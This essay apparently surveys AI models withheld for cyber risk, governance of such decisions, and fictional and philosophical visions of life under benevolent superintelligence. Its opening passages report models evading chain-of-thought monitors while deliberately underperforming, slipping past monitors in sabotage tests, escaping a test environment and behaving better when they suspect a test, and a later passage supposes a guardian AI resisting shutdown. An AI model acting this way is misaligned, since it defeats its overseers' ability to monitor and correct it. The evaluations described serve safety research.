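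Some of this monitoring relies on reading the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. This works only if the chain of thought accurately reflects the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. When researchers told it to do badly on a test on purpose, it could avoid detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors during certain sabotage tasks too. These results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade the monitors. In ordinary tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

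GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring even better in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks the monitoring already has little value in the cases that matter most, or soon will. That may be too pessimistic for now, since monitors can check what a model does as well as what it writes, and he accepts that they could still catch particular attempts. But models' growing ability to evade monitoring is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to keep a much cleverer system in a laboratory and watch it.

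Anthropic's results are more encouraging. It tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened test environment, where most tasks were impossible without leaving the environment. Mythos 5 left it in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Help Net Security also reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the 5.2 models' output than in that of any other recent Claude model. Part of the improvement could therefore come from models behaving better when a scenario looks like a test, though Anthropic also checks transcripts of real use inside the company.

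A company can block public access to a model with a simple code change, but containing the model itself is a research problem. The model could most easily affect the staff who use it every day.

### The case for holding back

Even a short delay can be useful if defenders use the time well. If maintainers with early access repaired 10% of the remaining serious flaws in the world's important software each week (an invented rate), 39% of the flaws would be left for attackers to find after nine weeks, and about 4% after 31 weeks, roughly the time from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2. A public release in the first week would have let attackers start searching for all of the flaws immediately.

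Many hospitals take months to install an update, and some old devices never get one. Each new model also finds flaws that the last one missed. A Mozilla engineer said in Anthropic's launch material that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found in the Firefox browser, though he added that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. So defenders may need a new head start with every generation, and each head start's value depends on the number of remaining bugs falling.

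Someone also has to choose the defenders. The first Glasswing members included large technology firms, a major bank, and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. A regional hospital or a small water company had to wait for its suppliers to fix their software. That is probably sensible, since Microsoft can protect more people than any single hospital can, but it means a private company decided whose software got safer first.

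The strongest argument for restricting these abilities is that misuse doesn't need many people. If 100 million people use a model and one in a million wants to shut down a power grid, the developer has 100 users to worry about, and a classifier that stops 99 of them still leaves one. Vetting a few hundred organisations is much easier, and an organisation with a name and a contract has more to lose. OpenAI's own tests suggest that refusals are hard to rely on. When testers used known tricks to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI adds further layers of protection, but if those layers failed, the other 8.5% would give a determined attacker a lot of help.

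The same reasoning applies much less well to a model's general abilities. Few people could do serious harm with excellent tax advice, and most could benefit from it. A company that withheld a whole model because one skill was dangerous would deny people tax advice in order to prevent hacking, and Fable 5 shows that companies can often separate the two.

### Kokotajlo's objection to secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that keeping the strongest systems secret is the wrong way to be careful. AGI is AI that can do roughly everything people's minds can do, and he expects that, by default, a leading company will hide such a system for months while using it to speed up its own research. Only a few dozen people would then be working out whether it was safe. An equally small group of executives and officials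 would read their reports and decide which warnings to believe.

Developing superintelligence in secret is unsafe because a small group under pressure makes mistakes that outsiders would catch, and thousands of scientists who might have spotted a problem wouldn't know it existed. It is unethical because everyone else would bear the risk without having agreed to it. If the project succeeded, the same few people would have enormous power over everybody outside it.

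Anthropic and OpenAI were more open about Mythos and Astra. Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview when almost nobody could use it, and OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day of forming that concern. So a company can restrict a model and still tell people that it exists and what it can do. Kokotajlo mainly objects to hidden development, so these announcements address part of his objection.

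Outsiders have little ability to check what companies say about models they withhold. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and another group tested Anthropic's 5.2 models before release, which helps. But as models get better at detecting tests, short tests become less informative, and more of the useful evidence comes from months of daily use. If a company withholds a model, only the company has that evidence. A public release lets thousands of people notice odd behaviour, but it also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it.

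Restricted access with outside inspectors seems better than secrecy or immediate release for a dangerous model. The inspectors would need to watch the company use the model over a long period and be free to publish their findings without asking permission. Otherwise the public would still be relying on the company's account of itself.

### O'Sullivan's question about who benefits

James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital culture, argued in a December 2025 essay for Noema that talk of superintelligence serves the people who claim to guard it. In his account, if the public believes that a godlike machine is coming and that only a few experts can handle it, people have a good reason to leave those experts in charge. Such talk also draws attention away from harm that AI companies are already doing.

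When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said the model was too powerful for ordinary customers, chose who could have it, and received a great deal of publicity. Ordinary customers could not check the claim by trying the model, and access became more valuable the more frightening the claim was.

But a claim can be true even if it benefits the company making it. Mozilla's engineers fixed real flaws in Firefox, and the UK AI Security Institute independently placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the best models for cyber work. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also fits poorly with O'Sullivan's view, because OpenAI had to admit that its newest model strayed outside its instructions. That is bad publicity for a company that wants people to trust it with superintelligence.

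His argument works better as a reason to examine who makes the decision. When a danger is serious enough for a company to keep a model from the public, someone outside the company should also have a say. O'Sullivan and Kokotajlo disagree sharply about how real superintelligence is, but both have reason to distrust an arrangement in which only the company withholding a model judges whether that is necessary.

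### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and other reports, each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. It is voluntary, and he called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

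An outside auditor could have made a real difference in the 2026 cases, such as by checking that OpenAI had paused the work it said it had paused, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra had the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. A board committee might have asked the same questions. Boards can dismiss chief executives, though they may not be able to when the chief executive controls the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

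The reported terms leave the central decisions with the companies. They don't specify which abilities a company must keep from the public, limit how long it may use a model privately before telling anyone, or give the public a right to anything it decides to keep. An auditor can report that a developer broke its own rules, but the developer wrote those rules and may rewrite them. The export controls on Mythos 5 had more force, because Anthropic needed the government's approval before its American customers could use the model again.

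## Life under a benevolent superintelligence, from the Culture to Deep Utopia

Auditors and export controls matter because the owners of a powerful AI may not care enough about everyone else, and because the AI may not do what its owners want. Even if neither problem arose, and a superintelligence with value alignment treated people generously for thousands of years, people still might not be in charge, and their lives would certainly change.

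The best-known picture of such a world is the Culture, a fictional society of about thirty trillion people in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its spaceships and artificial worlds. Banks's 1994 essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* explains how the society governs itself. It describes the institutions in enough detail to examine who effectively controls what, though fiction isn't evidence that real superintelligences would be kind.

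### Who decides things in the Culture

Anyone in the Culture may call a referendum on any subject at any time, and every citizen has one vote. If the question concerns only part of a habitat, every human or machine with a reasonable claim to be affected may vote. The Hub, the AI that runs the habitat, usually carries out the decision. People take turns as liaison officers, a role with no executive power.

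Suppose the residents of one of these habitats vote to turn a plain into a lake. The Hub digs the lake, and it would have planted a forest if they had voted for one, so the residents have effective control over their landscape. Any resident can also put a rival plan to the vote, which leaves them better off than the minister of transport, who could only accept or refuse her department's plan. However, the Hub is also the habitat's library, information point and telephone exchange, so residents who want to know what the lake would require, or whether the last one leaked, will probably ask the Hub.

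People have much less say on a starship, which doesn't need a crew. Banks describes their status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Even the most arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen when its guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

The Culture's people may have no say in what the Minds want. For almost all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed its other AIs, within broad limits. These limits require a new Mind to want to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and to enjoy thinking. Banks mentions no referendum on them, although they greatly affect people's lives.

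People in the Culture can refuse nearly anything. There are no laws, and the usual consequence of behaving badly is not being invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. Most people die after 350 to 400 years, but they can choose to live indefinitely or to sleep until something interesting happens. Groups can refuse too. When ships and habitats voted on whether to fight a major war, the minority declared itself neutral, and much of it never rejoined.

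Leaving the Culture is harder for an individual. Anyone may move to another civilisation, but they lose the Culture's technology. Contact, the branch that deals with other societies, also supervises the person's arrival so that they don't start with too big an advantage, and it may interfere later. This is reasonable if the person wants to rule a less advanced planet, but it also keeps people who have renounced the Culture under its supervision.

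### What the Minds do out of sight

Banks's novels show much more than his essay does of what the Minds do in secret. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails Gurgeh, a brilliant game-player, who then agrees to travel to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through an enormous game. The drone turns out to be working for Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which is using Gurgeh to bring the empire down. The empire's fall may save a great many people, but Gurgeh takes part without knowing the plan, and no citizen has voted for it.

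Mitchell Porter considers the Culture the outstanding portrayal of a tolerable world with superintelligence. He sees it as a permissive anarchy held together mostly by shared values, where the Minds preside invisibly and a few secretive agencies handle any crisis the Minds failed to foresee. This fits his general view that a superintelligence would rule in any case, so the best people can hope for is a ruler they can live with. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* also describes the Minds as governing the worlds where the Culture's citizens live, and finds this liberal utopia dark in places.

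A Culture citizen has enormous freedom in her own life and a real vote on her surroundings, but almost no influence on the direction of her civilisation. Many people alive today would happily accept that bargain. A voter in a country of 50 million already has almost no influence on world history, and unlike a Culture citizen, she can't switch off pain or live to 400. The important difference is that a large enough majority of voters today can dismiss their government, while nobody in the essay tries to dismiss the Minds.

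### Yudkowsky's complaint that people no longer matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the Minds however kindly they behave. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children supposedly defeat the White Witch, but Aslan does the real work and could have managed without them. People in the Culture likewise live alongside beings who have taken over the role of main character. When people want something, they ask a Mind, and they never need to become stronger or cleverer themselves.

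The Culture tries to make people feel useful by having them help less fortunate civilisations. Yudkowsky doesn't think this can justify their lives, because the Minds could do the same work better and faster. Also, if helping others were the only point of life in the Culture, its citizens would have nothing to live for once everyone was safe.

One reader replied that people could stay useful through trade, since a country that is worse at everything can still gain by specialising. Another reader answered with an example in which a Mind can turn one unit of resources into 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, while a person can turn it into only one widget or one gadget. With one unit each, a Mind and a person together can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, but two Minds can produce 1,000 and 2,000. Trade keeps the person in work only if nobody can use her share of the resources to run a second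 Mind.

Yudkowsky isn't against minds greater than human ones, but he would like people already alive to grow into them gradually, at whatever pace is good for them, and then decide what kind of galaxy they want. Until then, he would keep superintelligences off people's "local playing field". He also suggests that the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no conscious experience, because creating a new kind of conscious being is a huge step that nobody can undo.

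The trouble with gradual growth is that people would want to grow at different speeds. A commenter pointed out that somebody will want to become a Mind immediately. If one person in a million did, a world of 8 billion would have about 8,000 of them, and they would soon overshadow everyone else. Stopping them would require a speed limit, and whoever enforced it would have to be more powerful than any of them. So Yudkowsky's alternative may also need something like a Mind, though perhaps one that did much less.

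### What would change if people stopped ageing

Even a superintelligence that wanted to disturb people as little as possible would find it hard to withhold a cure for ageing. If it provided one, people might still have a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, mostly from accidents. That is roughly the risk a young adult in a rich country faces now. With a constant yearly risk *q*, the mean lifespan is 1/*q*, or 2,000 years in this case. The chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *q*)^*t*, which falls to one half after about 1,390 years, the median lifespan. The mean is higher because a few people live for an extremely long time.

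| Years after the cure | Share of people still alive |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 500 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 8% |

Careers would change first. In a university department with 20 professors who each stay for 30 years, a post opens every 18 months on average. If professors left only when they died, a post would open once a century. Machines might be doing most of the research by then, but people would still care who got to conduct the orchestra or captain the village cricket team, and the current holder might keep the position for 1,000 years.

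Children would become rare unless the population grew very large. A country of 60 million people with an 80-year lifespan has about 750,000 births and 750,000 deaths a year. At the new risk of death, only 30,000 people would die each year. If births continued at the old rate, the population would eventually reach 1.5 billion. To keep it at 60 million, people could have only 30,000 babies a year, and under-18s would make up just under 1% of the population, compared with more than 20% before. In the Culture, each person by convention gives birth to one child, and the population still grows slowly, but it has a galaxy to spread into.

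Inheritance would mostly stop moving wealth from parents to children. A 900-year-old would be as likely as a 20-year-old to survive the next year, so a daughter would be as likely to die before her mother as after her. Meanwhile, £10,000 in savings growing at 1% a year above inflation would become about £210 million in 1,000 years. People who owned assets when the cure arrived would have a vast head start on anyone born later.

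I worry less about the effects on public office in countries with term limits, but even good constitutions rely on death to remove people from power more than their wording suggests.

 

The nine judges of the US Supreme Court may serve for life. If they left only by dying, a seat would open about once every 222 years. A dictator would have an even chance of lasting 1,390 years. Voters would hardly change either, since only about 5% of the original electorate would die in a century. Countries could limit terms or tax old fortunes, but the people who benefited from the existing rules would still be around to vote on any changes.

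People with much longer lives might also become much more cautious. A climb with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death takes an average of about two weeks of life from someone with 40 years left, but two years from someone with 2,000 years left. A benevolent superintelligence that counted those lost years would have a much stronger reason to close the mountain to climbers.

These changes follow from giving people something most of them would ask for, even if the superintelligence makes no mistakes and does not want power.

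### Amodei's forecast from 2024

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects changes of this kind within years of the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

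He predicted that such AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He doubted it could do a century's work in one year, because cells take time to grow and scientists have to repeat experiments. The possible results he listed include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, curing most mental illness, and reducing cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. Lifespans might double to 150 years. His "dream scenario" for poorer countries was economic growth of 20% a year.

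Some of these figures extend old trends rather generously. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. A century at that pace would reduce them by 87%, so a 95% reduction would take more than a century's worth of progress at the past rate. He also points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But as he says, much of that came from preventing early deaths, and slowing ageing is a different problem.

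He repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said doubling lifespans within 5 to 10 years was "not at all crazy" if AI can compress a century of progress in biology into that period and if the doubling would otherwise take a century.

One part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI has since come true. By late 2026, AI systems were helping mathematicians prove unsolved theorems. His medical forecast can't be judged yet, because it covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. If that happened at the end of 2026, the results would be due between 2031 and 2036. Even then, as Amodei acknowledges in a footnote, we might not know whether lifespans had doubled, because nobody would have had time to live that long.

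Amodei wants people to stay in charge of this world. He doesn't think governments should hand over economic policy to an AI, and he hopes democracies will become stronger. But he also expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economy stops making sense, and one replacement he considers is an economy of AI systems that distribute resources to people according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. He ends by praising the Culture's values, with *The Player of Games* as his example. He describes Gurgeh's victory over the emperor but not how Special Circumstances got Gurgeh to play.

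### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom examines what people would do all day in a "solved world", where technology is about as advanced as it can be and people have also dealt with war, poverty and bad government. The book is about whether life there could still be worth living, and it largely leaves aside how anyone would get there.

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways people might become unnecessary. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people can still study, exercise, bring up children and improve their homes, much as happily retired people do now. In deep redundancy, the practical reasons for these activities disappear as well. Nobody needs to exercise or study, because a pill keeps everyone fit and a machine can put knowledge directly into the brain. An AI that knows people's taste better than they do can furnish their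 homes, and it may also be better than parents at comforting their children.

Bostrom still finds several things that could make such a life good:

- Pleasure, which technology could make far greater than anything people feel now.
- Rich experience, such as attending closely to beautiful or important things.
- Activities that people do for their own sake, even though a machine could produce the same result.
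- Artificial purposes, such as winning a game whose rules forbid asking a machine for help.
- Ties to other people and to traditions, which can give someone a reason to do a thing personally.

The last of these is probably the most promising. Suppose a grandfather asks his granddaughter to learn a family song and sing it at his birthday. A machine could sing it better, but he asked her to sing it. She has a real task that only she can do, and she didn't invent it to keep herself busy.

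Artificial purposes are less convincing when they imitate something that used to matter. *David Udell's Shortform* observes that machines could always leave people some unexplored mathematics or an unresolved evil, but that this would defeat the purpose. A discovery means less if an AI had to avoid spoiling it. Udell thinks people could still find plenty of meaning if they care about doing something significant for their own small part of the culture, which would include the grandfather's birthday.

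Amodei is more relaxed about this. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys swimming and video games without earning anything from either, and he thinks meaning comes mainly from relationships. That is a good answer to the fear that people would have nothing to enjoy, but it doesn't quite answer Yudkowsky, who wanted people's choices to have lasting consequences. Someone who is happy to be a slow swimmer might still mind if nothing any human did could affect whether there was a war.

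### Benevolence that is slightly wrong

So far, the superintelligence has understood correctly what is good for people. Two older stories describe what might happen if it were nearly right.

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots called humanoids follow a single rule, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They cook, clean and build without wages. But almost anything can hurt someone, so they forbid people to drive, use sharp tools or play rough sports. They also count unhappiness as harm and cure it with brain surgery. Their inventor tries to change the rule and fails. After they operate on him, he is cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. The main character then insists that he is perfectly happy, because he fears the same operation.

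The humanoids are still following their rule when they refuse an order. The rule requires them to obey people and to protect them, and protection wins whenever the two conflict. They forbid a dangerous hobby however much a person wants it, so she has no effective control over anything they consider unsafe.

In Stanisław Lem's *Return from the Stars* (1961), an astronaut comes home after more than a century to find that everyone has received a treatment that removes aggression. There is no war and very little violence, but people have also lost their appetite for risk and no longer want to explore space. Porter describes this world as peaceful and hedonistic but shallow and incurious. In the novel, people impose the treatment on each other, but Porter thinks an AI might come up with something similar if its idea of utopia were slightly wrong. He adds that many people would choose Lem's world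 if the only alternative were to carry on as before.

The mistake in Lem's world would be much harder to correct than the humanoids'. Williamson's main character at least knows something is wrong, but in Lem's world nearly everyone who might have objected has had the treatment and doesn't miss what it took away. A survey would show that people were safe, healthy and satisfied. The astronaut notices the loss because he was away when it happened.

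A system could also be right about what is good but wrong about what a person is. Porter discusses a story in which a well-meaning AI scans everybody's brain, then gets rid of the remaining biological humans because it has their digital copies. The AI has moved people to a safer place if a copy is the same person as the original, but otherwise it has killed everyone while believing it was looking after them. Philosophers haven't settled which is true, and asking the copies wouldn't help, since they would remember being the originals in either case.

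### An AI that only prevents disasters

A superintelligence might avoid most of these mistakes by doing very little. It could stop nuclear wars, engineered plagues and hostile AIs, and leave people to manage everything else. This is close to Yudkowsky's wish to keep superintelligences off the local playing field. It would let people shape their own history, though a good deal of that history would be bad.

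But a guardian that rarely acts would still have to watch almost everything. To stop an engineered plague, it would need to know what happens in every laboratory that could make one. To stop a rival superintelligence, it would have to supervise the world's computers. People would have to trust it to use this knowledge only for emergencies, and they could not check on it without its help.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a disaster. Suppose the guardian prevents only events that would kill more than a million people. The survivors of a war that killed 900,000 would ask why it didn't intervene, and if it lowered the limit to 100,000, survivors of smaller disasters would ask the same thing. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases of old age, so a guardian that knew how to cure ageing and withheld the cure would be letting a far larger disaster continue.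 Releasing the cure would transform careers, families and politics, but withholding it to preserve ordinary life would let tens of millions of people die each year, many of whom would want the cure.

People could perhaps set the limit by a worldwide vote and give the guardian no power to change it. They would then effectively control everything below the limit, for as long as the guardian kept to it. But they probably couldn't dismiss the guardian, because a campaign to switch it off would look to it a lot like preparation for the disasters it was there to prevent.

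### Whether people could opt out

A superintelligence could also transform life only for those who want it and leave everyone else alone. If a valley of 10,000 people refused the cure for ageing and lived for 80 years on average, about 125 of them would die each year, compared with five in a neighbouring valley of the same size that accepted it. Adults may have every right to refuse the cure, but it is harder to say whether they may refuse it for a six-year-old, who will grow old because of her parents' beliefs. The Culture's citizens would probably intervene. They allow people close to a badly treated child to supervise the child's upbringing, usually with a Mind's help, and they count depriving a child of education as bad treatment.

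Amodei worries that the people who most need help with their decisions might reject the technology that would provide it, and that the gap between them and those who accept it could grow until they became a "dystopian underclass". He doesn't think it would be ethical to force them to use it. He expects most people to accept it eventually, as they usually have with new technology, and suggests AI might help to persuade them.

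That last suggestion creates a difficulty. Suppose a 70-year-old widow asks her adviser whether to take the cure, and the adviser can predict a 90% chance that she will accept if it mentions her grandchildren first, but a 40% chance if it mentions her late husband first. Everything it tells her is true in both cases, but it has to choose an order, and it can predict roughly how that choice will affect her decision. A doctor's choice of words affects patients too, but a doctor can't foresee the effect so precisely. In the persuasion experiments, AI had already changed more minds than champion debaters, without knowing the participants as well as a lifelong adviser would.

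The adviser could choose the order at random, but then a coin toss would strongly influence whether she lived for 10 more years or 2,000. She might do better to choose a procedure for hearing such advice in advance, perhaps reading the case on each side, taking a month, and talking to friends who have chosen differently. This would give her more of a say, though she might ask the adviser which procedure was best.

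A right to opt out also needs someone to enforce it. Today, a religious community that wants to live without modern technology can go to court if officials harass it. The people of the valley would rely on the superintelligence to keep its own promise. Even if it kept that promise for 10,000 years, they would be safe only because their ruler chose to keep it.

### Teslo's case against handing over

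Some of the people building AI already expect to live under such a ruler. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo reports a conversation with a man who worked at a large AI company. He told her that he couldn't see any outcome other than rule by an AI, hopefully a benevolent one. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that this view, called "handoverism", was common there. She objects that most of humanity has never agreed to it, and she struggles to see what democracy would mean if people no longer decided where their civilisation was going. She also thinks its supporters haven't satisfactorily explained how people would remain useful to each other. Alexandr Wang of Meta had similar misgivings about handing society over to AI.

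Scott Alexander has defended one version of the idea. Teslo quotes him as saying he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish this. The doubt is reasonable, but it applies to any plan involving a superintelligence, including plans in which people give the orders.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that handover is deeply unwanted but thinks every alternative he has seen is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies know this and have no better plan. The alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject handover, and Barak would use AI to monitor other AI so that people can stay in control. Mowshowitz admires Barak's proposal but notes that it requires a cap on the speed of progress,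 which Barak doesn't know how to impose.

Others think that handing control to AIs could be right even if people had a choice. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that people who do this should choose AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their behaviour accordingly. Its author is very worried that AIs might otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century humans. Those beliefs surely contain serious errors, as every earlier century's did, and a population that no longer aged would be slower to replace them. But an AI that revised its ethics might reach conclusions that nobody alive could accept, and people would have no good way to tell whether those conclusions were right.

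In the Culture, machines already have a vote. A discussion from Forethought raises the possibility that if digital minds deserve political rights and greatly outnumber people, ordinary democratic principles would require handing power to them. With 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital minds, humans would have about 9% of the votes.

Teslo's argument about consent applies even to a benevolent AI. Someone who takes over a stranger's finances without asking has wronged her, even if he doubles her savings. Defenders of handover can reply that nobody consented to the present arrangement either, in which a few governments could start a nuclear war tomorrow. That is true, but voters can replace some of those governments, and they might not be able to replace the AI after a handover.

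Much of the disagreement arises because each side is comparing different options. The man Teslo spoke to compared rule by a kind AI with extinction, so he preferred the AI. The minister of transport was in the same position when refusing her department's plan would have left her with even more motorway. If people could instead delay superintelligence for 30 years, many who now accept a handover would presumably reject it. Teslo told the New York Times that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves.

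People could also hand over control for a limited time, such as 50 years, and then vote on whether to continue. If the AI had cured ageing at the start, about 97% of the original voters would still be alive, so nearly everyone would remember what it was like when people were in charge. But they would have spent 50 years without running anything, and most of what they knew about the alternatives would have come from the AI.
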